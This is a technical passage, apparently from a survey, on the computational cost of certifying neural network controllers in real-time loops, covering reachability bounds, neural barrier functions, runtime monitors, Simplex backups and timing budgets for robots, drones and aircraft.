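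The computer could instead treat all $T$ steps as one deep network and carry every bound back to the initial state. This preserves more cancellation between steps, but the number of matrix products grows roughly with $T^2$ instead of $T$. One test covered ten steps and used a neural network with random, untrained weights as the model of a system's motion. Applying CROWN this way gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach but took about 100 times as long. The extra matrix products explain roughly a factor of ten, so much of the gap probably comes from software.

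### Splitting the state set

Smaller sets give tighter bounds, so most tools split the initial set and take the union of the results. In the double integrator test, splitting the set into 16 pieces reduced Reach-LP's error from 1,590 to 34. The run time rose almost in proportion to the number of pieces, from 0.017 to 0.263 seconds. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, it rose from 0.11 to 1.74 seconds.

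Splitting each dimension of an $n$-dimensional state into $k$ parts produces $k^n$ pieces. Four parts per dimension gives 16 pieces for the double integrator and 4,096 for the quadrotor. At the measured rate, the quadrotor's 12-step calculation would take about seven and a half minutes. For a 12-dimensional state, the same split produces 16.8 million pieces.

A computer can avoid the full grid by splitting only where it helps. Everett and colleagues describe a method that simulates a sample of starting states, then halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated results. It computes the sets for both halves and repeats. The union of the computed sets is valid after every round, so the computer can stop after a fixed number of rounds. Another option is to choose in advance which dimensions to split. For the DiffReach quadrotor, halving only the roll, pitch and yaw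 angles gives eight pieces. At the longest horizon, this reduced the volume ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets from 42 to 24 per cent.

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) splits the set again at every time step, because pieces that start small may grow. It splits the set once for the CROWN bounds and then further for the dynamics, so several small pieces can share one round of network bounds. Merging the pieces into one box before each new split keeps their number constant but loosens the bounds somewhat. Without merging, splitting into $P$ pieces at each of $T$ steps could produce $P^T$ pieces.

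### Recent timings on a GPU

A GPU can process many pieces at once. The newest figures come from DiffReach, which ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 in 2026. One test covered 100 steps of 0.01 seconds for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables.

| Initial set | Time | Width of the hand's reachable set, horizontal / vertical |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0.053 s | 0.84 / 1.23 |
| 64 pieces | 0.119 s | 0.81 / 0.98 |
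| 512 pieces | 0.385 s | 0.74 / 0.90 |
| 100,000 sampled states, no guarantee | 1.094 s | 0.48 / 0.63 |

Processing 512 pieces took only about seven times as long as processing one. But 512 pieces ($2^9$) are enough to halve just nine of the 40 dimensions once, and the sets remained about one and a half times as wide as the sampled ones. A second test, with six linked quadrotors and 72 state variables, took 0.20 seconds for 100 steps covering two seconds of flight. Both tests used larger physical systems, so they do not directly measure how long it takes to bound a larger controller.

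DiffReach also ran online in a planner for a real Kuka robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object. The planner computes reachable sets for many possible action sequences and penalises sequences whose sets are large or enter a forbidden area. It replanned about 10 times per second, or 5 times with an extra step that adjusts the best plan to shrink its sets. The sets describe the object motion that a neural model predicts for a fixed sequence of planned actions. The calculation does not include the neural controller that carries out the plan, so the 10 Hz rate does not measure a complete neural feedback loop. The guarantee covers only the learned model, and any difference between the model and the real object needs a separate error bound.

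Bounds for larger systems took far longer to compute on ordinary processors. In 2021, Reach-LP took about 25 seconds on an i7-9700K for a model of a space station component with 270 state variables and three actions.

### Computing reachable sets before operation

An engineer can avoid much of this run-time work by computing a safe region of the state space in advance. The controller then only has to check whether the current state lies inside it. Everett and colleagues compute such regions by working backwards from a given target to find states from which the neural controller is certain to reach it. Loose network bounds make the region too small, so the check may reject safe states, but it accepts only states proven safe.

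In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a path-following wheeled robot. They use the Simplex architecture, in which an uncertified controller drives until a decision module switches to a verified backup. The backup's region of attraction contains the states from which it is sure to bring the robot back to the path. Before operation, they establish a small core region and extend it with states from which they can prove, using Taylor models, that the backup reaches the core. They do this separately for different operating conditions. At run time, the decision module combines the results that apply to the current conditions.

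The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, less than 10 per cent of the control period. In the hardware experiments, the uncertified controller was a neural network trained to imitate another controller. The proof covers the conventional backup controller, so the proof's run-time cost does not depend on the size of the neural network. Jäger and colleagues chose this approach because tight reachability analysis for nonlinear systems is usually too slow to run online, and its running time is hard to limit on an embedded processor.

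Other Simplex systems do compute reachable sets online. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes using real-time reachability to decide when to switch to the backup. Its example, RusTReach, combines real-time reachability with a learned navigation policy.

### Neural barrier functions

A barrier function replaces a sequence of reachable sets with a condition on the system's motion. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state and must satisfy three conditions:

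1. $B(x) \ge 0$ for every initial state.
2. $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state.
3. Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, the motion satisfies $\nabla B(x) \cdot \dot x + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$.

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the boundary, where $B(x) = 0$, the third condition prevents $B$ from falling. The system therefore cannot leave the region where $B$ is non-negative, which contains no unsafe states. This guarantee has no time limit, unlike one based on reachable sets.

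Researchers often train a neural network to represent $B$, but training does not ensure that the three conditions hold. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify verifying these conditions as the main computational bottleneck, with the size of the network and the number of state variables as the limiting factors. They bound $B$ with ordinary linear bound propagation and extend the method to its gradient. The gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and the entries of these matrices depend on the state, so the method must also bound products of two uncertain numbers above and below by linear functions. If the bounds are too loose to settle the conditions in some part of the state space, the method divides that part further.

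### Checking a barrier function during operation

An offline check mostly covers states that the system will never visit. With 100 grid points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional state space takes $10^{12}$ points, while covering a single path through it at similar spacing takes on the order of 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check a neural barrier function during operation, only near the states that the system could soon reach. Their monitor treats the controller as a black box but needs a model of the system and the limits on the controller's actions.

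At each observation, the monitor builds a cone of future states by expanding the current state step by step, assuming that the controller may take any permitted action. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor runs a binary search between the current state and an unsafe one to find a point on the barrier's boundary. The active and inactive neurons at that point define a region where the ReLU network is linear, so the monitor can test the barrier conditions there with linear inequalities. It then follows the boundary through neighbouring regions, where one neuron changes between active and inactive, as far as the cone extends. If any region fails the test, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

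The system keeps moving while the check runs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the time between observations and $h$ the warning time the fail-safe response needs. The soundness theorem requires every check to finish within $\varepsilon$ and to look $2\varepsilon + h$ ahead. A check that starts at time 0 may deliver its result just before $\varepsilon$, and the next result may not arrive until just before $2\varepsilon$. Until then, the monitor relies on the first result, which must still cover the following $h$ seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a warning time of 1 second, each check must look 1.2 seconds ahead.

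The experiment simulated one satellite approaching another while staying within its line of sight. The state had six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. Henzinger and colleagues tested 323 runs from random starting states and compared the monitor with SEEV, an offline verifier for ReLU barrier functions. Where the table gives two times, the first is for runs without a violation and the second is for runs with one.

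| Hidden layers × neurons | Offline result | Average time per step, 40 steps ahead | Average time per step, 200 steps ahead | Runs with a violation, 40 / 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Valid, 50 s | 2.5 ms | 4.1 ms | 0 / 0 |
| 4 × 8 | Valid, 253 s | 2.7 ms | 8.2 ms | 0 / 0 |
| 8 × 16 | No result after 2 hours | 2.8 / 6.2 ms | 4.0 / 7.8 ms | 5 / 164 |
| 16 × 16 | Invalid, 6 s | 3.1 / 6.5 ms | 4.4 / 8.9 ms | 5 / 181 |

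Average times ranged from 2.5 to 10.4 milliseconds across the lookahead distances in the main results. The monitor found violations in the barrier function that SEEV could neither prove nor disprove in two hours. The offline times show that disproving a barrier function can be much faster than proving one, since a single violation is enough to disprove it.

These are average times, but the theorem applies only if every check finishes within $\varepsilon$. The highest average is about a tenth of the control interval, but the paper reports neither a maximum time nor the hardware. The number of regions to check varies, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that it can be large when the system is near the barrier's boundary, where a late warning is most dangerous. In Jäger and colleagues' decision module, the worst case took about 150 times as long as the average. At that ratio, even a check that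 averages 2.5 milliseconds could take almost 0.4 seconds. Running overlapping checks on several threads with a longer lookahead would help, but the guarantee would still hold only if the computation time had a fixed limit.

The monitor has no model of the controller, so its cone allows for actions that the controller would never take. The cone grows faster than the true reachable set, for much the same reason that the sets computed from action bounds alone did in the double integrator test. At 200 steps, it covers 20 seconds of possible motion, and a violation inside it may be far from the satellite's actual path. The cone also starts from a single observed state. To cover sensor error, it would have to start from the whole perturbation set, which could add more regions of the barrier function to each check.

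## When the overhead fits a real-time control loop

If a controller waits for its bounds before acting, everything from reading the sensors to moving the motors has to fit inside the control period $T$:

$$t_{\text{sensing}} + t_{\text{forward pass}} + t_{\text{bounds}} + t_{\text{actuation}} \le T.$$

Each term is a worst-case time on the actual hardware, because an average can hide missed deadlines. A controller that acts 100 times per second and is late at one step in a thousand misses a deadline every ten seconds on average. CARRL has no forward-pass term.

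### Control periods of real systems

Control periods range from a fraction of a millisecond to half a minute. The chemical reactor in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* needs a new action every 30 seconds. Airborne collision-avoidance systems typically update their advice about once per second. The neural controller in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) steers a one-tenth-scale F1/10 racing car and must produce a command every 100 milliseconds.

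Drones need much faster control. Their innermost loop compares the measured rotation speed with the desired one and adjusts the motors. In slides on PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, Grob and Bresciani give this loop a default rate of 800 Hz and a range from 400 Hz to 4 kHz. The last column of the table shows how much of each period CARRL's mean time of 1.85 ms would take.

| System | Control period | Share taken by 1.85 ms |
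|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 30 s | 0.006% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 1 s | 0.2% |
| F1/10 car | 100 ms | 1.9% |
| PX4 rotation control, slowest setting | 2.5 ms | 74% |
| PX4 rotation control, default | 1.25 ms | 148% |
| PX4 rotation control, fastest setting | 0.25 ms | 740% |

The runs that Everett and colleagues timed took 1.85 ms on average, with a spread of 1.62 ms. A 500 Hz controller has a period of 2 ms, so the average run takes up 93 per cent of it and leaves 0.15 ms for the sensors and motors. A run that exceeds the mean by a tenth of the spread misses the deadline. If one run in 100 took 18 ms, as in the earlier illustration, a 500 Hz controller would miss at least five deadlines per second, while a 10 Hz controller would miss none.

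Even at 10 Hz, a mean and standard deviation do not prove that every run will finish in time. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity can lie far above its mean. With these two figures, it allows up to one run in about 3,700 to exceed 100 ms, or roughly ten per hour. The true number is probably far lower, but proving that requires an upper bound on the run time.

### Worst-case execution time

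Run time can vary even when the number of operations is fixed. On a single processor thread, the reactor's neural controller took between 0.48 and 1.85 ms per forward pass, and the slowest pass took three times as long as the average. The optimisation-based controller that it imitates took up to 85.79 ms, about four times its own average.

Caches are one source of variation in run time, because reading a weight takes longer when it is not already in the processor's fast memory. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) explains that measurements do not give a safe limit because the tests may never combine the slowest input with the least favourable starting state of the hardware. Analysis tools such as aiT and OTAWA instead derive an upper limit from the compiled program and a description of the processor.

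Timing analysis is easier on simple hardware. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) notes that manufacturers optimise mixed processor systems for average speed in ways that hinder this analysis, while processors with predictable timing are much slower than GPUs. It proposes using multiple vector processors, each with its own memory, and having the compiler schedule their access to shared memory in advance. Certified aviation hardware must have predictable timing, and *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) considers FPGAs a promising way to achieve it.

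For the F1/10 car, timing analysis guaranteed a result within 82.83 ms with fixed-point arithmetic, but could not guarantee the 100 ms deadline with floating-point arithmetic. If the forward pass takes up most of the 82.83 ms, interval bounds would add roughly another 166 ms and miss the deadline, even though they are among the fastest bounds to compute. A faster processor might finish the forward pass and the bounds in well under a millisecond, but it could be harder to prove a limit on its slowest run.

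Before analysing the hardware, an engineer has to know whether the amount of work depends on the observation.

| Calculation | Amount of work |
|---|---|
| Forward pass, interval bounds, forward mode | Fixed |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, if the code bounds every neuron | Fixed |
| Lipschitz test, or smoothing with a set number of copies | Fixed |
| α-CROWN | Fixed for a set number of steps, variable if it stops at a target |
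| Linear bounds that skip stable neurons | Variable, up to a known maximum |
| Linear programs | Variable |
| Branch and bound | Variable, with a maximum that grows exponentially |

Limiting the number of steps also makes the run time of some variable-time methods predictable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, shows how to cap either the execution time or the number of refinement steps, though this loosens the bounds.

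### Phase lag

A bound that meets its deadline can still make the system harder to control. While the computer works, the system moves, so the action responds to an older state. For an oscillation at $\omega$ radians per second, a delay of $\tau$ seconds shifts the response by

$$\phi = \omega\tau$$

radians. This shift matters most near the crossover frequency, which is roughly the fastest motion that the controller can correct. A loop's phase margin is the additional lag at that frequency that would bring it to the edge of instability.

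CARRL's bounds add 1.55 ms to a forward pass of 0.30 ms. At a crossover frequency of 50 radians per second, this delay adds a phase lag of 0.0775 radians, or about 4.4 degrees, which is about a tenth of a 45-degree phase margin. A delay ten times as long would use up nearly all of that margin. At 5 radians per second, the 1.55 ms delay adds only 0.4 degrees of lag.

Phase lag is therefore mainly a problem for fast loops. A controller that acts every 100 ms cannot correct oscillations faster than about 31 radians per second, and engineers normally set its crossover frequency well below that. The formula assumes a linear system, so for a neural controller it applies only to small motions around a steady state.

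Variable delays are harder to design for than constant ones. The computer can make the delay constant by holding every action until a fixed time after the measurement, but then every step takes as long as the time allowed for the slowest one. If that time is 10 ms, the delay adds 29 degrees of phase lag at 50 radians per second, even if most bounds are ready after 2 ms.

### Motion during the calculation

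The perturbation set describes where the system may have been when the sensors took their readings. To cover the state in which the action takes effect, it has to grow. If an obstacle approaches at a relative speed of at most $v$, a position error of $\epsilon$ becomes

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + v\tau.$$

At 2 metres per second, a 1.55 ms delay adds 3 millimetres of travel, and a 50 ms delay adds 10 centimetres. In Everett and colleagues' collision-avoidance task, the reward peaked at an assumed error of about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. If those distances are in metres, a 50 ms calculation could use up the whole 0.1-metre margin between them.

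The computer can reduce this growth by predicting the obstacle's motion and centring the box on where the obstacle should be after the delay. The box then only has to cover the prediction error. With a velocity error of up to 0.2 metres per second and an unknown acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared, a 50 ms delay adds 10 mm for the velocity and 4 mm for the acceleration. The guarantee then also depends on the obstacle staying within these two limits.

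The extra time needed to compute tighter bounds can therefore cancel their benefit. On Weng and colleagues' image classifiers, linear programming certified robustness to box-shaped errors about 10 per cent larger than Fast-Lin did. If a controller gained as much, the tolerated error would rise from 0.1 to 0.11 metres. At 2 metres per second, an extra delay of 5 ms adds 0.01 metres of error, which cancels this gain.

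### Running the check at a lower rate

In a fast loop, the controller can act at its usual rate while the check runs less often on another processor core. This suits a system that uses the bounds only as a warning. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested this arrangement on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Its neural controller had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and computed a forward speed and a turning speed from the robot's position and heading.

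Every 0.2 seconds, a laptop with an Intel i7 processor computed the robot's reachable set with POLAR-Express, a program based on Taylor models. If the set overlapped an obstacle, a backup controller steered the robot around the obstacle until the neural controller was safe again. The robot moves at no more than 0.22 metres per second, so it travels at most 4.4 centimetres from the start of one check to the start of the next. At 2 metres per second, it would travel 40 centimetres in the same time.

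Looking further ahead took longer and made the robot more cautious. The backup controller was in charge 27 per cent of the time with 10 verification steps and 32 per cent with 30. Yang and colleagues accepted a setting as real-time if its average run time was below 0.2 seconds, so individual results could still be late. They also assumed that the backup was safe. Their checks started from a single estimated position, so the guarantee did not cover errors in that estimate.

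Even when the check runs on a separate core, it must look far enough ahead to cover the wait for the next result, as in the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. The check and the controller may also compete for shared memory, which can slow the controller's forward pass.

### Computing bounds only when needed

Many observations are easy to certify, so the computer can run a quick test first and compute a tighter bound only if the test fails. Suppose a Lipschitz test certifies the example network's action at 60 per cent of steps, interval bounds certify another 30 per cent, and the computer runs Fast-Lin at the remaining 10 per cent. The bounds then take an average of 13,658 multiply-adds per step, equivalent to 2.5 forward passes. Running Fast-Lin alone at every step would take the equivalent of 17 forward passes. But a step that needs Fast-Lin now takes the equivalent of 19, because the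 computer runs interval bounds first. Computing tighter bounds only when needed therefore saves energy and frees the processor for other work, but it slightly raises the maximum computation per step, so the deadline is no easier to meet.

A shield is a program that checks each action against logical rules and replaces unsafe ones. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the run time saved by using a shield only in regions of the input space where the policy may be unsafe. They separated these regions from the safe ones before operation. The table compares average run times with those of the unshielded policy, for five trained policies per task.

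| Task | Shield always on | Shield only where needed | Steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–21.5 times | 29–45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions in Particle World, so most of its computation had no effect on behaviour. These figures are for a shield with 1,000 logical formulas, and the ratios would be different for robustness bounds.

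The trigger also takes time. One Mapless Navigation policy took 4.5 times as long to run with the shield always on as without it. Running the shield at only 2.1 per cent of steps should have cut this ratio to about 1.07, but it was 1.8. Much of the difference probably came from checking which region the robot was in. Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average before Corsi and colleagues merged them to make this check faster. Merging sometimes labels safe inputs as unsafe, which causes unnecessary shield calls but doesn't cause necessary ones to be missed.

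Offline verification for Particle World took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues used a sampling method instead for Mapless Navigation, so the larger savings there come with only a probabilistic guarantee.

How often the trigger fires depends on where the robot goes. The method in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) also leaves actions unchanged in certified regions and uses a shield elsewhere. The paper's indoor navigation task had a smaller certified volume than its outdoor task but needed fewer corrections, because corrections also depend on how often the policy enters uncertified regions and what it does there. An engineer therefore cannot estimate the load from the certified volume alone.

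### Reusing work from earlier steps

Consecutive observations are similar, so a bound over a larger box can cover several steps. Suppose a controller runs at 100 Hz, the position error is 0.1 metres and the obstacle approaches at up to 2 metres per second. A box that extends 0.2 metres in each direction from the measured position covers the obstacle's true position now and at the next five steps. The other inputs also change during this time, so the box must include a range for each of them even if the sensors measure them exactly.

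With all ten inputs uncertain, running Fast-Lin once every six steps averages 15,509 multiply-adds per step, or about three forward passes. Computing fresh bounds at every step takes up to ten forward passes, even with only two uncertain inputs. But the larger input box gives looser bounds, and all the work falls on one step unless the computer spreads it over several, which means starting earlier and using an even larger box. Reusing bounds also doesn't help CARRL respond faster, because CARRL chooses the same action as long as the bounds stay the same.

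α-CROWN can start from the slopes it found at the previous step, which remain valid even if the new box lies elsewhere. The computer still has to recompute the neurons' ranges, but it may need fewer tuning steps.

Branch and bound can reuse conflicts from an earlier search, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that the solver has proved impossible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a conflict remains valid if the new input set lies inside the old one and the new output condition is at least as strict. The input boxes around a moving robot's successive states usually overlap without one lying inside the other, so the first search would have to cover a box large enough to contain the later ones.

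The measured savings are modest. Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse offline, on sequences of related queries. It reduced the average time to find a digit classifier's robustness radius from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the average time to check neural certificates of a spacecraft docking controller from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Even the shortest of these times is more than 400 control periods at 10 Hz.

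### Computing regions in advance

For a system with few state variables, an engineer can store bounds for the entire state space. A controller the size of the Turtlebot's has three inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Dividing each input's range into 100 parts gives a million cells. Fast-Lin takes 20,864 multiply-adds for each cell, widened by the sensor error, so a processor that completes 10 billion per second needs about two seconds to do the arithmetic for all the cells. The lower and upper bounds on both outputs fill 16 megabytes. At run time, the robot only has to find its cell and read four numbers.

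The same resolution with ten inputs would produce 10²⁰ cells. Any further training also invalidates the precomputed table, because its bounds apply to only one set of weights. Each stored bound has to cover a whole cell as well as the sensor error, so it is looser than a bound centred on the observation.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines a neural network with a look-up table for aircraft collision avoidance. In its horizontal system, the network covers 99.65 per cent of the listed inputs on average, and the table covers the rest. On a workstation's GPU, one decision took an average of 33 microseconds in the horizontal system and 57 in the vertical one. Both times are far shorter than a one-second period, but the system defines outputs only at the listed inputs. An aircraft state between two listed inputs would need a further rule, and sensor error would need its own margin.

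A certified barrier function needs no table. For barrier networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Vertovec and colleagues certified the whole state space in 1.7 to 25 seconds, depending on the system. A network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds. After this offline work, checking an exactly known state takes one forward pass through the barrier network. If the state is uncertain, the computer must calculate a lower bound on one output. Doing this with CROWN-IBP takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

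### When the result is late

A backup plan can make a missed deadline harmless. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the system stores a sequence of commands already proved safe. At each step, the main controller proposes a command and a second controller extends it into a sequence, such as continuing briefly and then stopping. A decision module checks whether this new sequence keeps the system safe indefinitely. If it does, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system executes the next command of the stored sequence.

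The proof is by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, following it keeps the system safe, and only another safe sequence can replace it. Neither controller has to be correct, and both may be neural networks. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system, a safe initial sequence and the decision module.

This means the engineer no longer has to prove a worst-case time for the bound calculation, because a timer can stop it. Only the timer, the switch and the reading of the stored command must always be on time. Performance suffers when checks are often late, because the robot then spends much of its time braking or following old plans. Checks may also be slowest in difficult situations, as Henzinger and colleagues warn for states near the boundary of a barrier function.

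Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the method on robots crossing a circle and on groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Not every system has an obvious safe sequence. A car can pull over and stop, but fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving, for example in circles that do not intersect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the switch to a backup is abrupt, whereas other designs correct the main controller's command gradually.

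### The case for small networks

For a small network, the arithmetic fits within most of the periods in the table. On a processor that completes 100 million multiply-adds per second, a forward pass and Fast-Lin bounds for the example network take about 1 ms, or 1 per cent of a 100 ms period. Even if the worst case took ten times as long, 90 per cent of the period would remain. The run-time checks of Henzinger and colleagues fitted well within their control period on average, and those of Jäger and colleagues did so even in the slowest run.

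At PX4's default rate, the same processor would spend 79 per cent of the 1.25 ms period on the forward pass and Fast-Lin, or 13 per cent on the forward pass and interval bounds. Certified training can make interval bounds tight enough to use, though it may reduce performance somewhat.

Many drones also don't need a neural network in their fastest loop. PX4's *controller diagrams* show a chain of conventional controllers, in which an outer position loop sets targets and an inner loop controls rotation. If a neural controller replaced only the outer loop, it could run more slowly, leaving more time to compute bounds. The bounds would cover the targets it sends, and the engineer would need a separate argument that the inner loop follows them.

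### The case against large policies and fast loops

Small flight computers may have little time to spare even without bounds. *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning*, a guide for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, warns users who choose a fixed fast loop rate to make sure the processor has enough capacity, or "control can be compromised". With the dynamic setting, ArduPilot lowers the rate when the processor can't keep up. A bound calculation would compete for the same capacity.

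Cameras add work before the computer can start bounding the network's output. If a robot's position is uncertain, the computer must bound every pixel over all the images the camera might capture. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) measured this step alone for three simple simulated systems.

| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
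|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 s | 2.48 s | 2.34 s |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 s | 4.83 s | 4.92 s |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 s | 5.96 s | 6.03 s |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 s | 17.28 s | 26.20 s |

Even the fastest case takes longer than a 100 ms control period, even though the images are far smaller than an ordinary camera's. A controller could skip this step by assuming a small independent error in every pixel, but that assumption does not describe how an image changes when the camera moves.

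Network bounds also take longer to compute for larger networks. A fully connected policy with 20 hidden layers of 7,000 neurons has almost a billion weights. By the earlier formula, Fast-Lin needs about 63,000 times as many multiply-adds as a forward pass. That would take roughly six seconds on a processor that completes 10 trillion multiply-adds per second. Interval bounds would need only as much computation as two forward passes, but after 20 layers they would probably be too loose to prove anything unless training had kept them narrow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise treats complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as out of reach, and recommends monitors and verified backup controllers alongside other evidence.

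Engineers can still check, without bounding the network, what a large policy's command would do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) did this for an F1/10 car with an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer. The program uses the proposed command and a model of the car to compute the states the car could reach, then checks whether any of them overlap with obstacles or the edge of the track. The run time of this check does not depend on the size of the policy.

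The program first computes a coarse reachable set, then halves the time step and repeats as long as another repetition should fit within its time limit. Each repetition takes about twice as long as the one before. The car ran ordinary Linux instead of a real-time operating system, and the program ran more repetitions at the risk of occasionally missing a deadline. The check can account for errors in the car's measured state, but it does not detect whether a sensor error has changed the policy's command, and it accepts a changed command that is still safe for the car.
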